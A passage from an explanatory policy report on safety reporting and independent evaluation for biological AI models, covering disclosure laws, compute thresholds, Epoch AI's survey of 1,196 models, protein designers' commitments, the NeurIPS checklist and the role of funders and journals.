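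The code also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. The AI Office can therefore compare the company's evidence with an outsider's, which ordinary readers often can't do. Changes to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but those rules are separate from these duties.

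California's SB 53 has the clearest rule on redaction. A company that redacts a document it publishes must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A careful developer might publish a similar short notice even if the law didn't require it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

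A company could still comply with California's law and do badly on STREAM, because the law requires a summary of the results but not a sample question, the expert scores or the prompts. The company must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the evaluators don't have to agree with the summary. OpenAI's description of stronger safeguards in GPT-5.5 is an example of how that can matter.

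Illinois' SB 315 requires an independent audit from 2028, but California does not require one. An audit will help readers of model reports most if the auditor can see the unredacted tests and has to publish a conclusion about them. If the auditor checks only that a company followed its own procedures, a company with weak procedures could pass.

### Why most biological AI models fall outside these laws

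The laws cover models trained with a great deal of computing power. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, ten times as high, and reserve the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Evo 2, one of the largest biological AI models, is well below both limits, and most others are far smaller. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each training item. The biggest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. That is less than a quarter of the EU's limit and about one forty-fifth of the American one.

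A much larger version of Evo 2 would probably be exempt as well, because the laws cover only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model should be able to produce language, or turn text into images or video, but Evo 2 produces DNA sequences. The Commission can declare that a model below the computing limit poses a systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose.

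The revenue limit matters less than it might seem. Some large universities take in more than $500 million a year, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, takes in far more. But their biological AI models fall outside the laws because of what the models do and how much computing they need. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is probably covered, since it is a modified version of a general-purpose model and California also counts the computing used to train the original.

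In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report to the US government on models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training took more than 10²³ calculations. Training Evo 2 took about 22 times that many, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Arc Institute announced the model. The order required reports only to officials, so the public would not necessarily have learned more.

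Restoring the lower limit would cover the largest biological AI models but could still miss the most worrying ones. It would include Evo 2, whose developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but exempt a small model trained on laboratory measurements of the spread of dangerous viruses. A rule based on the training data, such as the levels proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues, would fit the risk better. It would also apply to many small university laboratories that have no staff to write safety reports and would need help.

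For now, no outsider has a legal right under these laws to see what the developer of a typical biological AI model withheld. A journal or funder could require an attestation for publication or a grant. For a small model this need not be expensive, because one biosecurity specialist could read the withheld results in a day or two and write a one-paragraph attestation.

### New promises in autumn 2026

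In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could avoid the main weakness of the GPT-5.5 assessment, which SecureBio had only a week to complete. They could watch how a company chooses its tests and see results it would rather not disclose. But they would depend on the company for daily access and would probably learn many trade secrets, which gives the company a reason to control what they publish. The pledges will be more useful to outsiders if the contracts allow evaluators to publish safety findings without permission.

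Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls and external auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment if the breach were discovered.

The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. It aims to speed up medical research and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind plans to provide trusted access to its leading Gemini models and its specialised science models. Access to the science models could be especially valuable, because outside testers have concentrated on language models.

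The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. If they pay the full amount, two-thirds of the money will come from companies whose models the laboratory may study. The companies have good reasons to want better defences against biological weapons, and their funding doesn't mean the findings will be wrong. But the government could publish the funding agreements so that readers can check whether a company can withdraw its money after an unfavourable result or delay publication.

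### What makes a checker credible

A credible checker needs enough access to find a problem, enough time to look for it, and a chance to test the final version of the model. SecureBio tested a variant of GPT-5.6 Sol that did not refuse requests. If the model had refused, SecureBio would have learned little about what it could do. The versions of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested differed slightly from the released model, and OpenAI wrote that SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version.

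OpenAI also invites researchers to look for jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards, and Hindustan Times reports a $50,000 bounty. Paying people to find failures is a good way to get serious attempts, and it could fill the gap that SecureBio left, although OpenAI chooses who takes part. Readers would learn more from the bounty if OpenAI published the number of attempts as well as any successes.

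Few people understand both dangerous viruses and AI models, and the companies hire some of them. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang led the computer-based uplift study while at Scale AI and joined OpenAI in June. The study came out months before the move, so the move is no reason to doubt it. But such moves mean that an evaluator may be assessing a future employer, or that a company may be employing its evaluator's former colleagues. Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should disclose their relationship with the developer, which could reasonably include recent job offers.

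An attestation should specify the field it covers, because expertise in biology doesn't extend to chemistry. SecureBio's tests are about biology. OpenAI uses biological tests to set its capability level for both fields because it reasons that biological threats could be more severe.

Independent evaluations are difficult to fund because the developer usually has the most money, and evaluators may want to please whoever pays them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, which would give an evaluator less reason to please any single company. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund. This might be quick, but the Forum belongs to the companies under assessment, and they could still favour evaluators who are lenient with all of them. An independent board could choose the evaluators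 instead. Government funding would avoid this problem, but a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may not welcome bad news about it either.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's claims, add independence and supply missing expertise. An evaluator can do all of this in private and may help the company make better decisions. The public benefits directly only if the evaluator can also say publicly that a claim is wrong.

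An evaluator's freedom to publish therefore matters most to outside readers. If an evaluator discloses that it had limited access or that the company paid it, readers can take that into account, but they can't do the same for a finding they never hear about. CAISI may well have had better information about GPT-5.5 than SecureBio did, but the public learned much more from SecureBio.

Full publication isn't always possible, and a small evaluator may not have time to write a long report for every model. A developer could at least show the evaluator its summary of the evaluation and publish the reply. This could be one line in the system card, such as "SecureBio has read this summary and agrees with it." If SecureBio didn't agree, the developer would have to change the summary or explain the disagreement.

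## Does publishing reports change what other developers do?

Outsiders could compare SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's because both organisations published one. Most developers of biological AI models publish nothing about risk, so outsiders have nothing to check. Supporters of model reports often hope that once one laboratory has explained how it tested its model, others will find it easier to do the same and more awkward to publish nothing.

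The practice of publishing reports can spread in several ways. Other developers may copy the format or promise to publish. Critics may score the reports and embarrass companies with poor ones. A funder or journal may ask for a report before it awards a grant or accepts a paper, and a legislature may make reports mandatory. If copying were enough to spread the practice, developers with no obligation to publish reports should do so anyway.

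### What Epoch AI found in 1,196 models

Epoch AI's 2026 survey, which covers models released since September 2024, is the best count of how far the practice has spread. Epoch AI searched SemanticScholar, OpenAlex and ChemRxiv, which index or host scientific papers, and got about 34,000 results. A language model read the titles and abstracts and discarded only the papers that clearly didn't introduce a relevant model. After a second screening of the full texts, another language model extracted details from the remaining papers. Epoch AI also included the leading ("frontier") language models and added by hand any notable biological models it already knew about.

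The survey looked for risk assessments (formal processes before release, such as consulting biosecurity experts), risk-related evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities) and safeguards. It counted only concrete actions, so a statement that the benefits outweigh the risks did not qualify.

Epoch AI published its results as percentages. The approximate counts below follow from them by arithmetic.

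| What the developer documented | All 1,196 models | Frontier language models (about 22) | All other models (about 1,174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.5% (30) | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 2.3% (28) | 19 | 9 |
| Any safeguard | 3.2% (38) | 95% (21) | 1.4% (17) |

According to Epoch AI, risk management before release is standard practice for frontier language models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Among other models, only about nine, including Evo 2, came with a documented test for dangerous abilities.

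The survey counted 17 models with safeguards, but some of these are probably not protein or DNA models. The survey also covers research assistants built on language models, and about 11 of the 17 used techniques suited to text-based systems, such as training a model to refuse requests or screening what users type. Only about six developers had filtered their training data, as Evo 2's developers did.

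Prominent models are somewhat more likely to have safeguards. Epoch AI identified 72 notable models, for reasons such as frequent citation or publication in *Nature* or *Science*, and 35% of them had safeguards. If all the frontier language models are among the 72, about four of the other 50 (8%) had a safeguard, compared with roughly 1% of the less prominent models.

The true figures could be higher. Epoch AI's language model may have missed some safeguards, and the survey left out about 165 papers that Epoch AI would have had to buy individually. Some developers may describe safeguards on a website but not in the paper, and drug companies rarely publish anything about the models they use in-house.

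A missing report also isn't always a failing. Protein engineering and small-molecule design models make up nearly half the database, and many of them may add very little risk. A rate of 1.4% would be acceptable if it covered the few models that could do serious harm, but the overall percentages can't show whether it does. Separate figures for the models that predict how pathogens behave would be much more useful.

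An earlier survey by the same organisation doesn't help to establish a trend. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) found safeguards for fewer than 3% of more than 360 models, close to the 3.2% in the 2026 survey. But the 2025 survey concentrated on recent frontier models and counted risk evaluations as safeguards, while the 2026 survey included many more obscure models and reported evaluations separately. Reporting could therefore have improved or worsened without changing the headline figure.

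### Why university groups rarely publish reports

The usual developer of a biological AI model is a university group, which has few of an AI company's resources. The company employs people to test models and write about the results, while in a university laboratory this work may fall to a doctoral student who will leave once the paper is published.

Developers' expertise is harder to judge. In December 2024, researchers associated with Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop protein-design software, answered a US government request for advice on the safety of biological and chemical models. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of protein researchers that received at most 54 answers to each question. When asked how they had evaluated biosecurity risks, some respondents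 described checking individual proteins they had designed, for example for toxicity, but none described testing a model.

Many respondents may have used models without developing any, so the survey is weak evidence about developers. But most respondents felt confident that they could evaluate the risks of their own research. If developers feel the same, a lack of confidence isn't stopping them.

A lack of suitable tests may well keep other developers of biological AI models from publishing similar reports. Any chatbot developer can test its model with SecureBio's virology questions, but biological AI models take in and produce such different things that no single test fits them all. RFdiffusion, for instance, produces the three-dimensional backbone of a protein, while ProteinMPNN takes a backbone and proposes sequences that would fold into it. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests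 doesn't help either, because a string of amino acids doesn't show what the user wants it for.

Curtis and colleagues knew of only four developers who had assessed a model's risks or tried to reduce them, and each had used a different method. The developers of AlphaFold 3 interviewed experts, while the developers of ESM3 compared versions trained with and without hazardous data. None of the four had decided in advance which result would require a safeguard.

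The most useful example for a small laboratory is probably the Protein Set Transformer, a model of viral genomes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its developers calculated what share of the viruses in their training data infect humans and other mammals, and how many of the sequences appear on official watchlists. They also asked independent experts to consider the model's effects before releasing the code and weights. These steps need few resources and give readers something to examine, though they don't measure what the model can do.

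Publishing habits also discourage safety reports. Reviewers of scientific papers look for new methods and good performance, and a section on misuse probably adds little to either. It may also make colleagues suspicious. When Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, which predicts whether mutations are harmful, it said it wanted to "prevent their use in potentially unsafe applications". Some protein researchers doubted that this was the only reason, and most respondents to the survey did not find the safety reasons given for restricting tools credible. A published report can therefore discourage other developers from writing their own if biologists come to see such reports as excuses for secrecy.

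AI companies also face disclosure laws that mostly don't apply to universities, partly because university models need little computing to train. Yet Curtis and colleagues point out that one of the best models for predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins takes minutes to train on a laptop.

### The protein designers' promise

Protein designers have tried to create their own norm. In October 2023, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held a summit on AI safety, modelled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for recombinant DNA research. The discussions led to *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), a statement published the following March. More than 100 researchers had signed it when GeekWire (2024) reported the launch. By April 2025 it had 186 signatories,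 including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker.

The signatories made ten commitments, two of which are directly relevant to model reports. In one, they promised to keep evaluating their software and to "identify and mitigate all meaningful safety and security risks". The statement suggests testing models before release and limiting the release of any model with a serious risk that its developers can't resolve. In the other, they promised to communicate the benefits and risks of their research, for example by disclosing risks and safeguards when they publish new software. A laboratory that followed the suggestions for both commitments would produce something close to a model report.

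However, the suggestions are optional. Signatories may carry out each commitment in whatever way is "appropriate for them", and the statement doesn't define a meaningful risk. It also warns against ever overstating risks or using them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments, and that a signature did not imply support from the signer's institution. In *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, the education company DeepLearning.AI welcomed the statement but found it "relatively short on concrete actions".

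The organisers said the next and most important step was to put the statement into practice. In January 2025, software developers and policy specialists met at a workshop in Washington, DC to discuss how to do this. Rosetta Commons (2025) also mentions surveys of scientists and a teaching module on biosecurity for protein-design courses at Johns Hopkins University. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* summarises the workshop's recommendations, which focus on making DNA order screening work against AI-designed sequences, weighing the benefits and risks of design tools, and keeping scientists in touch with policymakers.

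Signatories seem to have made more visible progress on screening than on reporting. Two of them, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, worked on Microsoft's study of the flaw in DNA-screening software, which fits the signatories' commitment to help improve screening. This emphasis follows from the reasoning in the statement that a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Screening protects against harmful designs from any tool, including tools whose developers didn't sign the statement.

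There is little evidence that the promise produced reports. Epoch AI's survey, which begins six months after the statement was published, found only about nine documented evaluations outside the frontier language models. Even if signatories' laboratories did all nine, that would be few for a group of 186 mostly senior scientists. Nobody seems to have counted how many signatories released a model in that time, or how many of those models needed testing. Someone with access to Epoch AI's full data could find out by matching the models to the list of signatories.

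Some signatories had also adopted the practice already. They included Patrick Hsu and Brian Hie, who helped lead the work on Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. A preprint from their team in late February 2024, ten days before the statement appeared, described leaving out viruses that infect eukaryotes. Signing the statement therefore can't have prompted that decision, though the 2023 summit might have.

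### A conference checklist

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist that appears at the end of their papers. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer yes, no or "N/A", which, according to the guidance, means that the paper "poses no such risks".

Papers on biological design can answer "N/A". *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (Maus, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language models propose and refine molecules. Some of the peptides it designed worked against drug-resistant bacteria in laboratory tests. The paper answers "N/A" on the grounds that it releases no data or models of potential concern, although it shares its code. One of its authors, Cesar de la Fuente-Nunez, signed the protein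 designers' statement. That doesn't mean he broke his promise, since the paper discusses its wider effects in an appendix and the work is aimed at new antibiotics.

A second paper shows that readers can learn little from the answer. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence–structure co-design* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way of searching for new proteins, DNA and RNA with existing models. Liu, Cao and colleagues also answered "N/A", because they were not releasing a new pretrained model. But in the same checklist they acknowledged that design methods like theirs could be misused, and promised that any code they released would come with a warning that its outputs need expert review and biosafety screening. That warning is a modest safeguard, so "yes" would have been at least as accurate.

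Two papers are too few to show how common such answers are, and neither suggests bad faith. The problem is mainly the question, whose examples of risky releases are language models, image generators and data collected from the internet. A biologist could reasonably conclude that it doesn't apply to biological work. It also covers only models and data, whereas both papers offer a method for guiding models that other people have already released. NeurIPS could fix much of this by adding a biological example and extending the question to methods and code.

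The checklist has one clear advantage over the protein designers' statement because authors must answer it publicly for each paper. Anyone can read the answers alongside the paper and dispute them.

### Late reports and falling scores

Reporting is much more common among AI companies, but even their reports are sometimes late or missing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues graded came out at the end of June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that it would not write one because the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and its model card is dated 20 August, about six weeks later.

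At a 2024 summit in Seoul, all three companies had promised to be open about how they manage severe risks. The delays matter because when a report comes out after launch, customers and officials have to decide how to respond to the model without it. OpenAI may have had a good reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, but a company that decides for itself which models are at the frontier also decides when it has to report.

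In 2026 the clearest gaps in evaluation are among open-weight language models, because most of the model families RAND reviewed had undergone none of the evaluations it looked for.

Critics have tried to improve reporting by scoring companies. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found in July 2025 that only three of seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological terrorism. This is compatible with Epoch AI's 95% figure for safeguards, because Epoch AI counts models and a few companies release several a year. Reporting may therefore be largely the practice of three firms rather than of the whole industry. The index's summer 2026 edition ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, so the top companies are still competing for position.

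The broader Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about topics such as training data, computing and the effects of their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, partly because companies gave the scorers information they had not published before. This rise is some of the best evidence that comparing companies publicly can lead them to disclose more. But Wan, Klyman and colleagues report in the 2025 edition that the average fell to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

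The 2025 edition used revised criteria and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive. A company's total score also doesn't show whether it reports biological tests. Still, if transparency were an established norm, scores should have fallen less, even with harder questions and new companies.

Wan and colleagues also found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they assessed all scored in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, scoring can improve the worst reports without producing many excellent ones.

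No comparable index covers universities. Epoch AI could produce one, but the public version of its database doesn't show which models have safeguards, so developers of models without them avoid embarrassment.

### Examples, promises or laws

AI companies began publishing reports before the laws that now require them, so those laws can't have started the practice. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 in March 2023. Four months later, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their new models. European and American disclosure laws began taking effect in 2025. Companies may still have hoped that publishing voluntarily would make strict laws less likely. DeepLearning.AI similarly thought the protein designers' statement might "forestall onerous regulations".

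Universities give a rough indication of whether examples are enough. Their researchers could read the same system cards for free, and the developers of Evo and ESM3 had shown how to adapt some of the ideas to biology. Yet fewer than 1% of the models outside the frontier group came with a documented evaluation. The comparison is imperfect because universities also have less money and fewer suitable tests.

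Developers of open-weight language models resemble OpenAI and Anthropic more closely. Existing biology tests work on their models, and some of these developers are large companies. OpenAI published its worst-case study of gpt-oss in the hope of guiding them, but few visibly followed its example. Some may have tested their models privately, and some of the models in RAND's review were released before the study. Still, for many developers, an example and a set of tests were evidently not enough to get them to do the same.

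Examples seem to have had more influence on what reports contain, at least among developers who already publish them. Reed and colleagues criticised the three leading reports of 2025 for not explaining concretely which results would have changed the company's conclusion. OpenAI's 2026 system cards give numerical thresholds for two biological design tests. Critics had asked for this change, but OpenAI may have made it for its own reasons. Data exclusion may have spread similarly. Arc Institute and EvolutionaryScale both used it in 2024, and Arc Institute used it again for Evo 2.

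Published reports may also influence other developers through the law. California requires documents much like those the leading companies were already publishing. Legislators could see from those documents what was practical to require, and companies that already published them had less reason to object. On this view, OpenAI's early system cards affected other developers mainly by making it easier to write a rule that covers them.

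California's law could provide better evidence, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If reports from companies above that threshold improve after 2026 while those from slightly smaller companies don't, the law is probably the cause. If both groups improve, shared commitments and the example set by other developers are more likely explanations.

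### When reporting becomes box-ticking

A rule or a promise can lead a developer to publish a document without running a test. For example, a researcher can meet the NeurIPS checklist's requirement with a sentence. Similarly, companies may add easy evaluations if they are scored on how many they run, or write a policy that nobody uses if they are scored on having one.

*Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) collects the exact wording of between 10 and 20 statements from developers of biological tools and other AI models. It is meant as a reference for developers who know their tool could be misused but aren't sure how to discuss it. This helps small laboratories, but it also makes it easy to paste in a paragraph about misuse and do nothing more. The repository reduces this problem by listing statements that acknowledge risk separately from evaluations, so readers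 can see which developers only acknowledged the risk.

Epoch AI counts only concrete actions, which works well for excluding empty statements but doesn't show whether a test was poor. Readers can learn more by checking whether test results affect a developer's decisions. Over several releases, a developer that takes its tests seriously should sometimes delay a model, restrict it or add a safeguard because of a result. If every report reaches the conclusion the developer wanted, the models may all have been safe, or the tests may never have been able to change a decision.

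Some routine is desirable, though, as with the checklist that airline pilots complete before every flight. A short standard form would work well for most biological AI models, provided that its questions have checkable answers, such as "Which viruses were in the training data?" rather than "Have you considered the risks?"

### What funders and journals could ask for

Funders and journals can reach the university groups that the laws don't cover. The organisers of the protein designers' statement expected to work closely with both, and the workshop addressed its recommendations partly to funders.

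Journals can influence developers because most academics need to publish. They could require a short risk statement with every biological AI model and send the few worrying models to a biosecurity reviewer. But journals usually review a model too late to affect its release. Arc Institute published Evo 2's weights in February 2025, and *Nature* published the paper 13 months later. Stricter journal rules could have improved the paper's description of the safeguards, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

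A funder can ask before training begins, when a laboratory can still change its data or release plans. Many participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* stressed the importance of such early steps, even though the workshop was about publication. They also discussed sorting research into tiers, so that higher-risk projects would get more scrutiny without delaying the rest.

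Curtis and colleagues make the most practical proposal. They want government agencies to provide standard sets of tests and expert advice, and funders to favour applicants who use them. Researchers would also commit to an evaluation plan before they had any results. This would take a laboratory almost no extra work, and the plan could state which result would lead to a safeguard, filling one of the gaps in the four assessments that Curtis and colleagues found.

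Some funders already include biosecurity reviews in their funding decisions, and NTI's *Biological research funders prioritize stronger biosecurity and biosafety practices* describes a meeting where they explained how. At the meeting, NTI also previewed a tool to help funders make decisions about high-consequence research, and the group discussed AI design tools. Funders could publish how many applications their biosecurity reviews have changed, to help other funders decide whether to adopt such reviews.

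Requiring a full report on every model would waste a lot of effort. Curtis and colleagues argue that testing all biological AI models would be impractical and unnecessary. Reporting could instead concentrate on the models that others build on. In Epoch AI's database, 253 models (about one in five) are retrained versions of existing ones, and 58 of those are based on ESM-2, a family of protein language models. A thorough report on ESM-2 would give the developers of those 58 models a starting point, and most would only have to describe what they had changed. But a team that had retrained the model on data from dangerous viruses would still need to run its own tests.

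For low-risk models, a two-sentence explanation would be enough. A developer could write, "We did not test this model for misuse. It predicts how well drug molecules dissolve, and we judged that it would add little to an attacker's abilities." Readers could dispute this explanation more easily than "N/A".

Anyone who asks for more than this should help pay for it. Curtis and colleagues warn that a small group that cannot vet users might not release its model at all if access controls were compulsory. Testing requirements could have the same effect. A funder could add the cost of an outside evaluator to the grant, as it might for a statistician, or pay for one team to serve many laboratories.

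Funders' rules don't bind a company that pays for its own research, and a rule from an American agency may not reach a laboratory in China, which together with the United States produces most of the models in Epoch AI's database. Funders could test whether a requirement works before copying it widely. One funder could introduce it for a random half of its grants for biological AI models and compare the two groups after three years. It should count how many laboratories tested their models and how many changed a release because of the results, as well as how many filled in the required form.
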